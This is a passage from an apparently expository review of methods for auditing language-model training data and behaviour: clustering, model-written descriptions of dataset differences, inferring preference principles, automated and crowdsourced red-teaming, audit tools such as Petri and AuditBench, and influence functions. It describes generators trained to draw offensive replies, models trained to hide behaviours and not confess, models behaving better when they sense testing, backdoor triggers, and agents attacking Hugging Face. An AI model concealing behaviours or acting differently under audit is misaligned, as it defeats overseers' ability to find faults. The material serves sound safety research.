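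The groups still tend to follow subject matter. Jiang and colleagues clustered embeddings of 1,000 written solutions to school maths problems, hoping to separate styles of reasoning, but got one group about time, distance and speed, one about money, and one about counting objects. They then tried a model that accepts an instruction with each text, and told it to represent the solutions by their "step by step reasoning style". This produced nearly the same three groups. Embeddings of 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style also clustered by topic.

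There may also be no correct set of groups to compare the clusters with. *Beyond One Output* (2026), which examines how people compare texts written by language models, describes a participant who had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog was always named Fido, and the participant couldn't say whether that made the stories similar. An auditor looking for repetitive training data would want the stories in one group, but an auditor checking for violent plots might not.

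Embedding clusters are also harder to name than topics, because they come without a list of words. The auditor has to read some of the texts and guess what they have in common, and the guess may fit only those texts. Jiang and colleagues tested for this by giving a language model only the clusters' descriptions and asking it to assign each solution to one of them. The model matched 98% of the counting group and 94% of the money group to the right description, but only 42% of the group about time, distance and speed, so an auditor who relied on that description would be wrong about most of the cluster.

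### Descriptions written by a language model

Naming a cluster means describing how its texts differ from all the others. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) automated this task for any two groups of texts. They used one language model, the proposer, to suggest differences and another, the verifier, to check them.

The proposer was GPT-3, which at the time could read only about 2,000 tokens at once. Each prompt contained five texts from each group and an unfinished sentence for the model to complete: "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Five random texts might not show the difference, so the researchers first trained a classifier to tell the groups apart and drew texts from the 5% it was most confident about. They also drew texts from the top 20% and from the full groups. With ten sets of texts at each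 of these three levels and two completions per set, they had 60 candidate descriptions.

A completion based on ten texts can easily be wrong about the other thousands. The verifier therefore read 400 random pairs, each with one text from either group, and answered whether the first text fitted the description better than the second. Since a model may be inclined to say yes to everything, it answered again with the texts swapped. For a description $s$ and texts $x_1$ and $x_0$ from groups 1 and 0, with $V=1$ for yes and $V=0$ for no, the score is

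$$\hat h_s(x_1,x_0)=\tfrac12\big(V(s,x_1,x_0)-V(s,x_0,x_1)+1\big).$$

A pair scores 1 if the verifier picks the group 1 text both times, 0 if it picks the group 0 text both times, and 0.5 if it gives the same answer in both orders. A description that averages 0.5 does not distinguish the groups. The system returned the five descriptions with the highest averages.

To test it, the researchers took 54 classification datasets for which people had already described what set one class apart. They counted a success when at least one of the five descriptions had the same meaning as a human one or came close:

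| System | Successes out of 54 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, no verifier | 4 (7%) |
| The same model with a verifier | 17 (31%) |
| The same model, fine-tuned to propose differences, with a verifier | 33 (61%) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, with a verifier | 41 (76%) |

Checking the proposals raised the success rate from 7% to 31% without any change to the proposer. These figures somewhat overstate success in practice, since a user who doesn't know the answer still has to decide which of the five descriptions to believe.

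The system also found faults in datasets. Given the true and false sentences from MultiNLI, it found that the false ones contained negative statements, one of the artifacts Gururangan and colleagues had found by counting words. In a collection of spam text messages, it found that the spam had more hyperlinks. To test whether this mattered, Zhong and colleagues gave ten of their own work messages that contained links to a classifier trained on the collection. The classifier labeled all ten as spam, but none of them after they removed the links.

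Several research groups had misunderstood what another dataset contained and used it to test whether models can recognise subjective writing. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as plot summaries, and the original paper confirms that this is what its creators collected. A model could therefore do well on the test by recognising reviews.

The system described clusters about as well as one of the researchers did. For each of ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences, the researcher read 20 texts, wrote a description, and then picked the best of the system's five descriptions. Crowdworkers judged both on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance, and the system's descriptions averaged 0.80 and the researcher's 0.77. The comparison included only one person, who also helped the system by choosing its best description.

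### Giving the model a goal

Two collections of text usually differ in many ways, most of which don't interest the auditor. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added the user's goal to the proposer's prompt. It also increased the number of texts to up to 25 from each collection.

The new verifier judged one text at a time. If $T(h,x)$ is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that description $h$ is true of text $x$, then the validity of the description is the difference between the averages for collections $A$ and $B$:

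$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}[T(h,x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}[T(h,x)].$$

The researchers split each collection in half. The system proposed and checked descriptions using only the first half. People then judged the descriptions against the second half, so that a description couldn't succeed just by fitting the texts it was based on.

They tested the system on 300 artificial problems with known answers. In each, the collections differed in the way the user had asked about, but differed more obviously in another way. For example, one collection might be mostly about sport and entirely in English, and the other mostly about art and entirely in French. If the user asked about topics, "is in English" was wrong because, although true, it didn't describe a difference in topic.

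With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system's top description matched the right answer in 27% of problems. This fell to 15% without the goal, and to 8% with the goal but no verifier. The system had one attempt per problem, compared with five in the 2022 test, and a description such as "is about a sports team" didn't count as equal to "is about sports". Accepting similar answers raised the match rate from 27% to 53%.

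Word statistics do badly on this kind of problem. When Zhong and colleagues used a word-based classifier to find the difference in topic between an English and a German collection, its top words included "the" and "die" (the German article), because such words best separate the two collections. The classifier also does poorly on differences that don't show up in individual words, such as the sentence structure of biblical scripture. But when a difference does show up in the vocabulary, counting words takes less compute and is easier to check.

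An auditor with a single corpus has to choose a second group before using either system. It might be last year's version of the corpus, the documents a filter removed, or everything outside one cluster. This choice limits what the auditor can discover, because a fault equally common in both groups won't appear as a difference.

### Principles behind preference labels

Preference data comes with a natural comparison, between the preferred responses and the rejected ones. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, adapted propose-and-verify to this case. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles called a constitution. The inverse problem is to start from the judgements and find a list of at most $n$ principles that would lead a model to reproduce them:

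$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{with } |c|\le n,$$

where $p_o$ are the original preferences and $p_M(c)$ are the ones that model $M$ gives when it follows constitution $c$.

Their method has five steps. First, a language model reads preference pairs one at a time and suggests principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". Many suggestions are near-copies, so the second step clusters them by their embeddings and the third keeps one at random from each cluster. In the fourth step, a model applies each principle to the pairs and judges whether the principle favours the first response, favours the second, or isn't relevant. The fifth step discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or that fail to help, ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect answers, and keeps the top $n$.

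The ranking favours weak principles that apply to almost every pair. In PRISM, a collection of preferences from a diverse group of people, Findeis and colleagues found that preferring the "overly lengthy" response was relevant to 96.9% of pairs and correct for 57.7% of those. In 1,000 pairs, that would be about 559 correct and 410 incorrect, for a net score of 149. Preferring a numbered list was correct much more often (71.6%) but relevant to only 17.7% of pairs, for a net score of 76. The 10% rule would also discard a principle that perfectly explained a fault planted in 1% of the data.

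When the researchers looked specifically for biases, they left out the fifth step. They tested 400 candidate principles on 1,000 pairs from PRISM and Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of LMArena), picked out the ones that suggested a bias, and tested those again on about 13,000 pairs. A third dataset, AlpacaEval, played no part in suggesting the principles:

| Principle | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
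|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the overly lengthy response | 52.2% correct (relevant to 80.4%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| Prefer a numbered list | 73.4% (12.2%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| Prefer neutrality over information | 50.0% (2.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

Findeis and colleagues say that the preference for length is consistent across the datasets, but the evidence from AlpacaEval is weak. The principle was relevant to about 520 pairs there and got 52.2% of them right, which is consistent with no preference. The preference for lists is better supported. The two larger datasets show opposite preferences on neutrality, much as LMArena and HH-RLHF do on refusals.

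The researchers also tested whether constitutions could reproduce labels on new data. They reversed every label in AlpacaEval, generated constitutions from 65 pairs, and had GPT-4o use them to label 65 others. It agreed with the reversed labels 66% of the time, compared with 27% when it chose the better response without a constitution. With the original labels, a constitution made almost no difference, because GPT-4o already tended to choose the responses the annotators preferred. The test is therefore least informative when the annotators and the model share a bias.

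A constitution that reproduces the labels may not describe the annotators' reasons. Findeis and colleagues note that several constitutions can fit the same data equally well. People who choose longer responses may be choosing them because they are more complete. To find out whether length itself matters, a researcher would have to compare long and short responses with the same content.

### How many descriptions survive checking

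Language models easily produce plausible descriptions, so the usefulness of these methods depends on checking them. When Findeis and colleagues left out the fourth and fifth steps, their constitutions did worse on every dataset, and no better than chance with reversed labels.

Testing many descriptions creates a risk of chance findings. If an auditor tests 60 false descriptions and accepts any with a p-value below 0.05, three will pass on average, and there is a 95% chance that at least one will. Zhong and colleagues (2023) required a p-value below 0.001. They ran their system on 675 real comparisons and tested about 120 descriptions for each, or 81,000 in total. If all of those had been false, about 81 would have passed by chance, but 3,296 passed.

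Chance can't explain most of these differences, but many could still be wrong, because a p-value accounts only for sampling error. If the verifier tends to label texts as business language when people wouldn't, and one collection has more of the texts it mislabels, a larger sample will make the false difference look more certain.

The researchers had people check 21 of the 3,296 on the half of the data that the system hadn't seen. To allow for the number of tests, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$th of $m$ with $k/m$ times the acceptable share of false findings. They set that share at 10% and reported that 13 of the 21 passed. By the standard formula, the 13th p-value, 0.070, is slightly above its cut-off of 0.062, so 12 may be the safer count.

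Roughly 60% of the descriptions passed, which is probably better than the system's usual performance. The researchers had picked the 21 partly because they expected them to pass with fewer than 200 texts. Checking these 21 cost about $1,500, and checking all 3,296 at the same rate would have cost about $235,000.

The verifier overestimated all 13 differences, with validity scores averaging 0.29, compared with 0.12 for the human judges. For instance, it scored the claim that bots' tweets more often contain business or finance keywords at 0.35, while people scored it at 0.08. Some of the gap may come from hesitant human answers, which pull the averages closer together, and some from the verifier's use of the same texts that the descriptions were based on. The two sets of scores still ranked the differences in a similar order (a correlation of 0.71), so an auditor could use the verifier to decide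 which claims to check first.

Reported differences are harder to check when there are more than two groups. Jiang and colleagues had a language model list differences between pairs of responses, then summarise or cluster the lists. They counted a difference as real if a second model found it at least one percentage point more often in the target group. When they compared one chatbot with nine others, the differences found this way passed the test less often than those found by their SAE method. When they compared only two sets of responses, the methods did about equally well. They suggest that summarising loses the details that distinguish one model from the rest.

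### Dependence on the texts the model reads

Verification only filters out false descriptions, so it can't supply a true one that the proposer missed. If a fault affects 1% of texts and the proposer is given 25 at random, the sample has a 22% chance of containing at least one case and less than a 3% chance of containing two or more. Choosing texts with a classifier, as Zhong and colleagues did, helps only if the fault is part of what separates the two groups.

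Newer models are still unreliable at this task, even though they can read far more at once. In their test with ten planted texts among 990 ordinary ones, Jiang and colleagues gave a language model all 1,000 in a single prompt and asked for up to ten correlations, including small ones. They ran the test ten times, shuffling the texts between runs and setting the model to choose its most probable answer each time. The model found the planted patterns in some runs and missed them in others, so an auditor who asked only once could have concluded that the data was clean.

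Running the proposer several times on different samples and orders would catch more, although some of the new proposals will repeat earlier ones in different words. People can also add their own descriptions. In a preliminary experiment for the 2023 study, Zhong and colleagues wrote descriptions for 30 to 50 groups of Wikipedia texts and compared them with GPT-3's. GPT-3's descriptions included something the researchers had missed for nearly every group, while the researchers' included something missing from GPT-3's for about a third of the groups.

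## Red-teaming the model to reveal faults

An auditor can also red-team the trained model instead of inspecting its training data. Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model behave badly. It works even when the developer keeps the training data secret, and it shows which faults the model learned, whereas a corpus scan also finds harmful text that had no effect on the model. But when red-teaming produces a bad reply, the auditor still has to trace it back to the training text that caused it.

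### The automated loop

People can red-team a model by hand or automate the process with three programs. A generator, usually a language model, writes a test input. The target, the model under test, answers it. A classifier then scores the answer, for instance from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The auditor uses the scores to steer the generator towards inputs like those that exposed faults, then repeats the process.

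If $p_r$ is the generator's distribution over inputs $x$, $p_t$ the target's distribution over answers $y$, and $r$ the classifier's score, the generator is looking for inputs that raise the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r,\;y\sim p_t(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The auditor needs the target's answers but not its weights or activations, so an outsider can run the loop too. The loop can miss a fault because the generator never writes an input that triggers it, or because the classifier doesn't recognise the resulting answer as harmful.

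### Half a million questions for one chatbot

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran this loop on a chatbot made from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, by giving it an introduction that described it as respectful and polite. The generator was Gopher without that introduction. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher that the researchers had fine-tuned on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

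The researchers compared four ways of generating questions. The simplest, zero-shot generation, had Gopher continue a numbered list of questions to ask someone. They sampled until they had 500,000 different questions. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive, but only 2.3% of the questions.

For few-shot generation, the researchers put five of those questions at the top of the list as examples. They picked each example with probability proportional to $e^{r/0.1}$, where $r$ was the score of the reply to that question. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1.

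For supervised learning, they fine-tuned the generator on the zero-shot questions that had led to offensive replies. For reinforcement learning, they started from that fine-tuned generator and rewarded it with $-\ln(1-r)$, where $r$ is the reply's score. The reward is 0.7 for a reply scored 0.5 and 4.6 for one scored 0.99. A generator trained this way tends to settle on one successful question and repeat it, so they added a penalty for moving away from its starting point and tried three penalty weights.

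| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Overlap between questions (Self-BLEU) | Offensive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
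| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

Self-BLEU measures how much of a question's wording also appears in other questions, so a higher figure means less variety. The last generator had the most hits, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those asked, in some form, what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The zero-shot questions are probably more useful to an auditor who wants leads into the training data, despite their low hit rate, because a thousand versions of one question help little more than a single version.

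Perez and colleagues used k-means to divide the 18,444 zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies into 100 clusters. One cluster asked what the chatbot would do without rules or consequences, and the chatbot tended to go along with the premise. Another asked about embarrassing moments and drew vulgar replies. Grouping the questions this way gives an auditor specific faults to describe and investigate.

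The generator doesn't have to be as large as the target. A version of Gopher with 7 billion parameters drew offensive replies to 4.3% of its zero-shot questions, slightly more than the version 40 times its size, and its questions overlapped less with one another. The researchers also had the generator hold conversations with the chatbot. Offensive replies became more common as the adversarial conversations went on, and one offensive reply made the next more likely, so single-question tests miss some faults.

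Automated and human attackers found partly different faults. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 didn't occur in BAD. Some of this gap must come from BAD's small size, since it has only about 5,000 conversations. But people also relied much more on offensive questions, which suggests that some of the gap comes from differences in how they attacked.

### How many hits are false alarms

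On BAD, the classifier was right 84.5% of the time. If it had wrongly flagged 15.5% of the chatbot's safe replies, it would have produced over 70,000 false alarms from half a million questions, far more than the 18,444 replies it flagged in total. Its false-alarm rate must have been much lower on these mostly ordinary conversations, at around 3.7% or less. That limit still allows for a very wide range of outcomes. Assuming the classifier caught 85% of the truly offensive replies, the numbers are:

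| False-alarm rate on safe replies | Safe replies flagged | Share of the 18,444 hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 2,400 | 13% |
| 1% | about 4,800 | 26% |
| 2% | about 9,800 | 53% |
| 3.7% | nearly all | about 100% |

Reading 200 randomly chosen hits would estimate this to within about seven percentage points and take far less work than generating the questions. Perez and colleagues advise using a classifier that raises many false alarms only to suggest candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

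Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how far the choice of evaluator matters. They attacked two of Meta's Llama models with the same automated method and had eight evaluators judge the same 1,040 responses. One of the researchers also labelled every response by a written guideline and judged 48 of them to be successful attacks, or 4.6%. The error counts published for four of the evaluators give these rates:

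| Evaluator | Flagged | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 82% | 56% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 69% | 94% | 2.0% |
| Search for phrases of refusal | 68 | 60% | 85% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 22% | 27% | 4.5% |

The false-alarm rates cover much the same range as those in the previous table, so all of that table's rows are plausible. Many of OpenAI Moderation's false alarms were refusals that mentioned a bomb. It scores the response without the request, and it has no category for misinformation, which explains most of what it missed. The newer Llama model looked easier to attack than the older one when scored by OpenAI Moderation, harder when scored by the HarmBench classifier, and about as easy when scored by the human labels. Those labels come from a single person, so they are only a reference point, but they are enough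 to show that a hit rate means little without a description of how the researchers decided what counts as a hit. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

Classifiers can also pick up spurious correlations from their own training data. The classifier Perez and colleagues used rated 3.5 times as many of the generator's questions offensive as replies. In BAD, the classifier's training data, a person trying to provoke the chatbot always wrote the first message, so the classifier had learned that opening messages tend to be offensive. The researchers corrected for this by putting "Hello" before each question, which reduced the number of flagged questions by a factor of 3.5.

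The classifier's false-alarm rate on ordinary questions doesn't apply to questions from a generator trained with reinforcement learning. The generator's reward comes from the classifier's score, so it will learn to elicit any kind of harmless reply that the classifier mistakes for a harmful one. The 42.3% hit rate therefore needs a human check more than any other figure.

### People as attackers

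Later in 2022, the AI company Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack language models with 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports the 38,961 attacks they made. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At every turn, the crowdworker chose the more harmful of two responses, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

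At the main pay rate of $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, the attacks would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000. They were less varied than you might expect from the number of people, because about 50 people made about 80% of the attacks. Some filled in a template repeatedly to finish more tasks. Paying people per task can therefore make their attacks as repetitive as those of a generator rewarded for each successful attack.

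The crowdworkers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. This can't be compared with the 3.7% for zero-shot questions, because the crowdworkers were trying to cause harm, had several turns to do it, and judged the results themselves. Ganguli and colleagues also had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations. With the attacker's own rating included, agreement was 0.32 on a version of kappa for multiple raters. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's rating. Replacing the classifier with a person therefore doesn't settle what counts as a successful attack. The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, much like the projects without detailed guidelines in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

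Some responses also take expertise to judge. A crowdworker without training in chemistry can't tell whether a model's instructions for making a drug would work.

People bring variety that a generator might not. The researchers plotted embeddings of all the attacks and found expected groups, such as attempts to get insults, but also a small group about animal abuse and another of subtle attempts to get misinformation. Yet no one tried to get the models to write malicious software, although the models' training data included code. The crowdworkers' data also lacked some kinds of attack, such as some based on role-play, that had worked in the researchers' own informal tests. Neither the 300 people nor the half a million generated questions came close to covering everything a model might do.

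Developers train models on red-teaming results, so mistakes in those results can add new faults to the training data. Ganguli and colleagues used the choices between responses to train a model that scores harmlessness, and published the attacks with HH-RLHF. When both responses were harmful, one still got the better label, as in many of the HH-RLHF conversations that Chehbouni and colleagues coded.

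### Deciding what counts as harm first

An auditor who already has a good classifier for some kind of harm could run it over the training data and remove what it flags, so it isn't obvious why they should red-team the model for that harm. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to earlier work, including that of Perez and colleagues. The objection is right that red-teaming adds most for faults the auditor can't yet define well enough to scan for, but I think it goes a little too far, since a scan doesn't show whether the model learned the fault.

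Their method has three steps. They explore by sampling many of the target model's outputs, grouping them by the model's internal activations or by embeddings, and drawing evenly from the groups to include rare kinds of output. They then establish a definition by having people label these outputs and training a classifier on the labels. Finally, they exploit the model's weaknesses by training a generator with reinforcement learning against that classifier. The first two steps amount to hand coding the model's outputs instead of its training data.

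They used this on OpenAI's GPT-3 to look for false statements. They had planned to use the categories "true" and "false", but many of the outputs were opinions, vague remarks or obscure claims, so they added "neither". Two people labelled each of 20,000 statements by whether a typical person would know it to be true or false. The two labellers agreed on 60.5% of the statements. For 27.7%, one chose "neither" and the other didn't, and for 11.7%, one chose "true" and the other "false".

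For comparison, the researchers trained a second classifier on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims. The generator trained against this classifier led GPT-3 to produce mostly toxic or violent text that made no claim. The classifier still rated 95% of these completions as false, compared with 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements. Because it had no category for text that was neither true nor false, the generator could earn a high reward without eliciting any falsehoods.

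The generator trained against the custom classifier wrote prompts about American politics, and GPT-3 completed them with text on subjects that often attract misinformation. The classifier rated 74% of these completions as false, compared with 30% of the original statements. This is better than the result with CREAK but still weak evidence. The classifier correctly identified only 44% of false statements in a validation test, and the generator was trained to elicit text that this same classifier would rate as false. Many of the published completions are also garbled fragments. The experiment is more convincing as a demonstration of how a generator can exploit a classifier than as a measurement of how often GPT-3 stated falsehoods.

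Replacing the human coders with a language model didn't work. Casper and colleagues had ChatGPT label the same statements, and its labels matched the human ones on 54% of them, a kappa of about 0.25. The generator could exploit a classifier trained on ChatGPT's labels as easily as the one trained on CREAK. Language models have improved a lot since 2023, so a newer one might do better.

### Rewarding variety

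Casper and colleagues also rewarded the generator for varied prompts, measured by the distance between their embeddings within each batch. Without this reward, the generator for GPT-3 wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples. In an earlier test on GPT-2, a generator trained without the reward produced little except the words "would" and "you" and drew no toxic replies. When the reward was included, a separate classifier labeled 31% of GPT-2's completions toxic, compared with under 1% of its ordinary output.

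In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) used an idea from exploration research, in which a program gets a reward for reaching new situations. They reward their generator for novel test cases as well as for harmful replies, so it gets less reward for repeating a successful question. They report that it covered a wider range of test cases than existing methods and was at least as effective.

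Another approach is to define in advance how the prompts should vary. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) keeps prompts in a grid, with kinds of risk along one side and styles of attack along the other. At each step, a program picks a prompt from the grid and a cell to aim for, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. A second model then compares the target model's replies to the new prompt and to the one already in the cell, to decide whether the new prompt should replace it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that covers the same method, explains that the method reuses old prompts because one that works for one kind of crime often needs only small changes to work for another.

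With ten kinds of risk and ten styles, the grid has 100 cells, and an empty cell shows the auditor where no attack has worked yet. A novelty reward gives no such overview. But someone has to choose the grid's categories beforehand, which *Rainbow Teaming* lists as a limitation, along with the heavy use of computation. A grid therefore suits a thorough search for known problems. A novelty reward can lead the generator to problems nobody thought of, though the classifier still has to recognise them.

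### Automated audits in 2025 and 2026

These experiments used models that are now obsolete, and mostly tested for a single bad reply. Newer tools test how a model behaves over a long task. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model takes the generator's place. A researcher describes a suspected fault, such as the target deceiving users. The auditor invents a scenario, plays the users, and simulates the results of any software tools the target calls. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it. The basic loop is the same as in the earlier experiments, but the auditor can react to each answer within a conversation.

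Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and may behave better than usual, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make scenarios more realistic, as well as 70 new scenarios. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Other researchers combine Petri with human work. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on scenarios from Petri, a related tool called Bloom, and people, who also reviewed all the machine-written scenarios.

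Nobody knows every fault in an ordinary model, so it is hard to say how many an audit misses. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by training 56 models to have hidden behaviours and not to confess to them, then gave an investigating agent different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write diverse prompts for the target, which supports the earlier emphasis on variety.

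In these experiments, models that had learned a hidden behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and further training against discovery made auditing harder still. An auditor can therefore find a hidden behaviour in a model trained on one dataset and miss the same behaviour in a model trained on another.

Red-teaming can also miss a fault if it runs too few trials. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the misbehaviour behind an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. A tool built on Petri got another developer's model, GLM 5.2, to show each of the four steps of the misbehaviour in simulation, but some steps took far more trials than others. By the rule of three, 100 audits that don't find a behaviour are still consistent with it occurring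 in up to 3% of such scenarios.

An audit may also find no faults because of how the auditor model was trained. *ANCHOR* (2026) warns that existing auditor models may refuse to play a malicious user, or may play one but fail to draw out harmful actions. Either failure makes the target model look safer than it is.

### From a bad reply back to the data

The easiest faults to trace are those where the model repeats its training text word for word. Perez and colleagues found that their chatbot repeatedly generated a joke about dyslexic people, searched the corpus for it, and found it 546 times. A developer can delete those copies before training the next model. Without the chatbot's output, developers would have had little reason to search for that joke among billions of documents.

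They also checked all the replies to the 500,000 zero-shot questions for copied text, defined as 13 consecutive words that also occur in a training document. They found 1,709 such replies (about 0.3%). In 106 of them, the question asked for a quotation. In 821, the 13 words occurred exactly once in the corpus, so the auditor can identify the document. When the words occur many times, the search gives a list of candidates but doesn't show which of them the model had to be trained on to produce the reply.

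A reply can also look like a leak when it isn't one. In a separate test with 100,000 questions, the chatbot's replies contained 2,790 different phone numbers, of which only 479 (17%) were in the training data. It had apparently made up the rest. The replies also contained 825 different US social security numbers. Only 32 were in the training data, and 31 of those looked like obvious fakes such as 123-45-6789. The real leaks included phone numbers that belonged to private individuals and occurred only once in the training data. An auditor without access to that data would have had no way to tell which leaks were real.

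Most bad behaviour isn't copied from the training data, so the text of a reply gives the auditor little to search for. An insult could come from thousands of rude forum posts, a few badly labelled preference pairs, or something outside the training data. When Perez and colleagues asked the same questions about many groups of people, the chatbot was more often offensive about white men than about several religious minorities. They suspected that the cause was the introduction in its prompt, which told it to be respectful and inclusive. If they were right, searching the training data would have been a waste of time, and changing a few sentences of the introduction might have fixed the problem.

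Further training can hide a model's fault without removing the data that caused it. Ganguli and colleagues built all their chatbots from the same family of language models and added different safety measures. At 52 billion parameters, the chatbot trained with human feedback gave less harmful responses than the one that was only prompted to be harmless. Both had learned from the same pretraining corpus, so the difference is not evidence of how clean that corpus was. An auditor using red-teaming to judge pretraining data would do better to test the model before any safety training.

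Red-teaming also can't reveal a behaviour that none of the inputs trigger. If none of 500,000 questions had led to an offensive reply, the true rate would probably be below six in a million, but that estimate would apply only to questions like those the generator writes. A backdoor activates only on a particular phrase. If the phrase consists of three arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is one of 125 trillion possibilities, and ordinary questions would almost certainly never contain it. The loop's feedback doesn't help either, because inputs close to the trigger score no higher than any others. Both a random sample of the corpus and a very large red-teaming run could therefore miss Souly and colleagues' 250 planted documents.

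Red-teaming also misses faults that look harmless, because a classifier for offensive text isn't trained to detect them. A generator that wrote maths questions would have made Tulu 3 add "I hope it is correct" thousands of times, but the classifier would have given every answer a low score. Reading or clustering the answers would have been a better way to notice the phrase.

When a fault leaves no such phrase to search for, the auditor has to estimate how much each training example contributed to the behaviour. Training data attribution aims to do this.

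## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

Researchers who work on training data attribution start by asking how much a model's behaviour would change if a developer removed one training example and trained the model again.

To trace a behaviour back to training examples, researchers have to express the behaviour as a number. They usually use the model's loss on a query, a text that shows the behaviour, such as an offensive reply. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text, so a lower loss means the model is more likely to produce it.

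### The cost of retraining

The direct method, called leave-one-out, is to retrain the model once for every training example, each time leaving that example out. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took 1.5 hours on one GPU. Repeating that 10,000 times would take about 20 months, even for such a small dataset. Some approximations retrain on random subsets of the data instead, but they still need hundreds of runs.

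Even with unlimited computing power, leave-one-out can produce misleading results. The joke that Perez and colleagues traced had 546 copies in the corpus. Removing any one copy would change almost nothing, so each would score near zero even though together they caused the behaviour.

### The influence function

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the effect of one example without retraining. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained model's parameters, and suppose they minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples. Now give an example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises

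$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

At the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$, the gradient of this expression is zero. The gradient of the first term was zero at $\hat\theta$, and for a small move it becomes roughly $H(\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. Therefore

$$H(\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

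That is how far the parameters move. To find out how the behaviour $\phi$ changes per unit of extra weight, multiply by the query gradient $\nabla\phi$:

$$\mathcal I(z)=-\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The training gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a parameter change, which is larger in directions where the rest of the data constrains the parameters less. The query gradient then converts the parameter change into a change in behaviour.

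*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) defines influence this way, with the minus sign. If $\phi$ is the loss on the query, a negative score means that extra weight on the example lowers the loss and so promotes the behaviour. Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$, which changes the loss by about $-\mathcal I(z)/n$. Other researchers leave out the minus sign, so their positive scores mark the examples that promote the behaviour. An auditor who confuses the two conventions will delete the examples that were suppressing the behaviour.

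The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neither is generally true of language models, so the result is only an estimate. The Hessian is also enormous, with $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent and simplifies each layer's part of the Hessian. Jiao and colleagues describe the results on larger models as mostly qualitative, so we can't judge from them how well the method would do at a practical task such as filtering. The method is also still slow. In a timing test by Kowal and colleagues, it took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 training examples. At that speed, a million examples would take about 13 days.

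### TracIn and LESS

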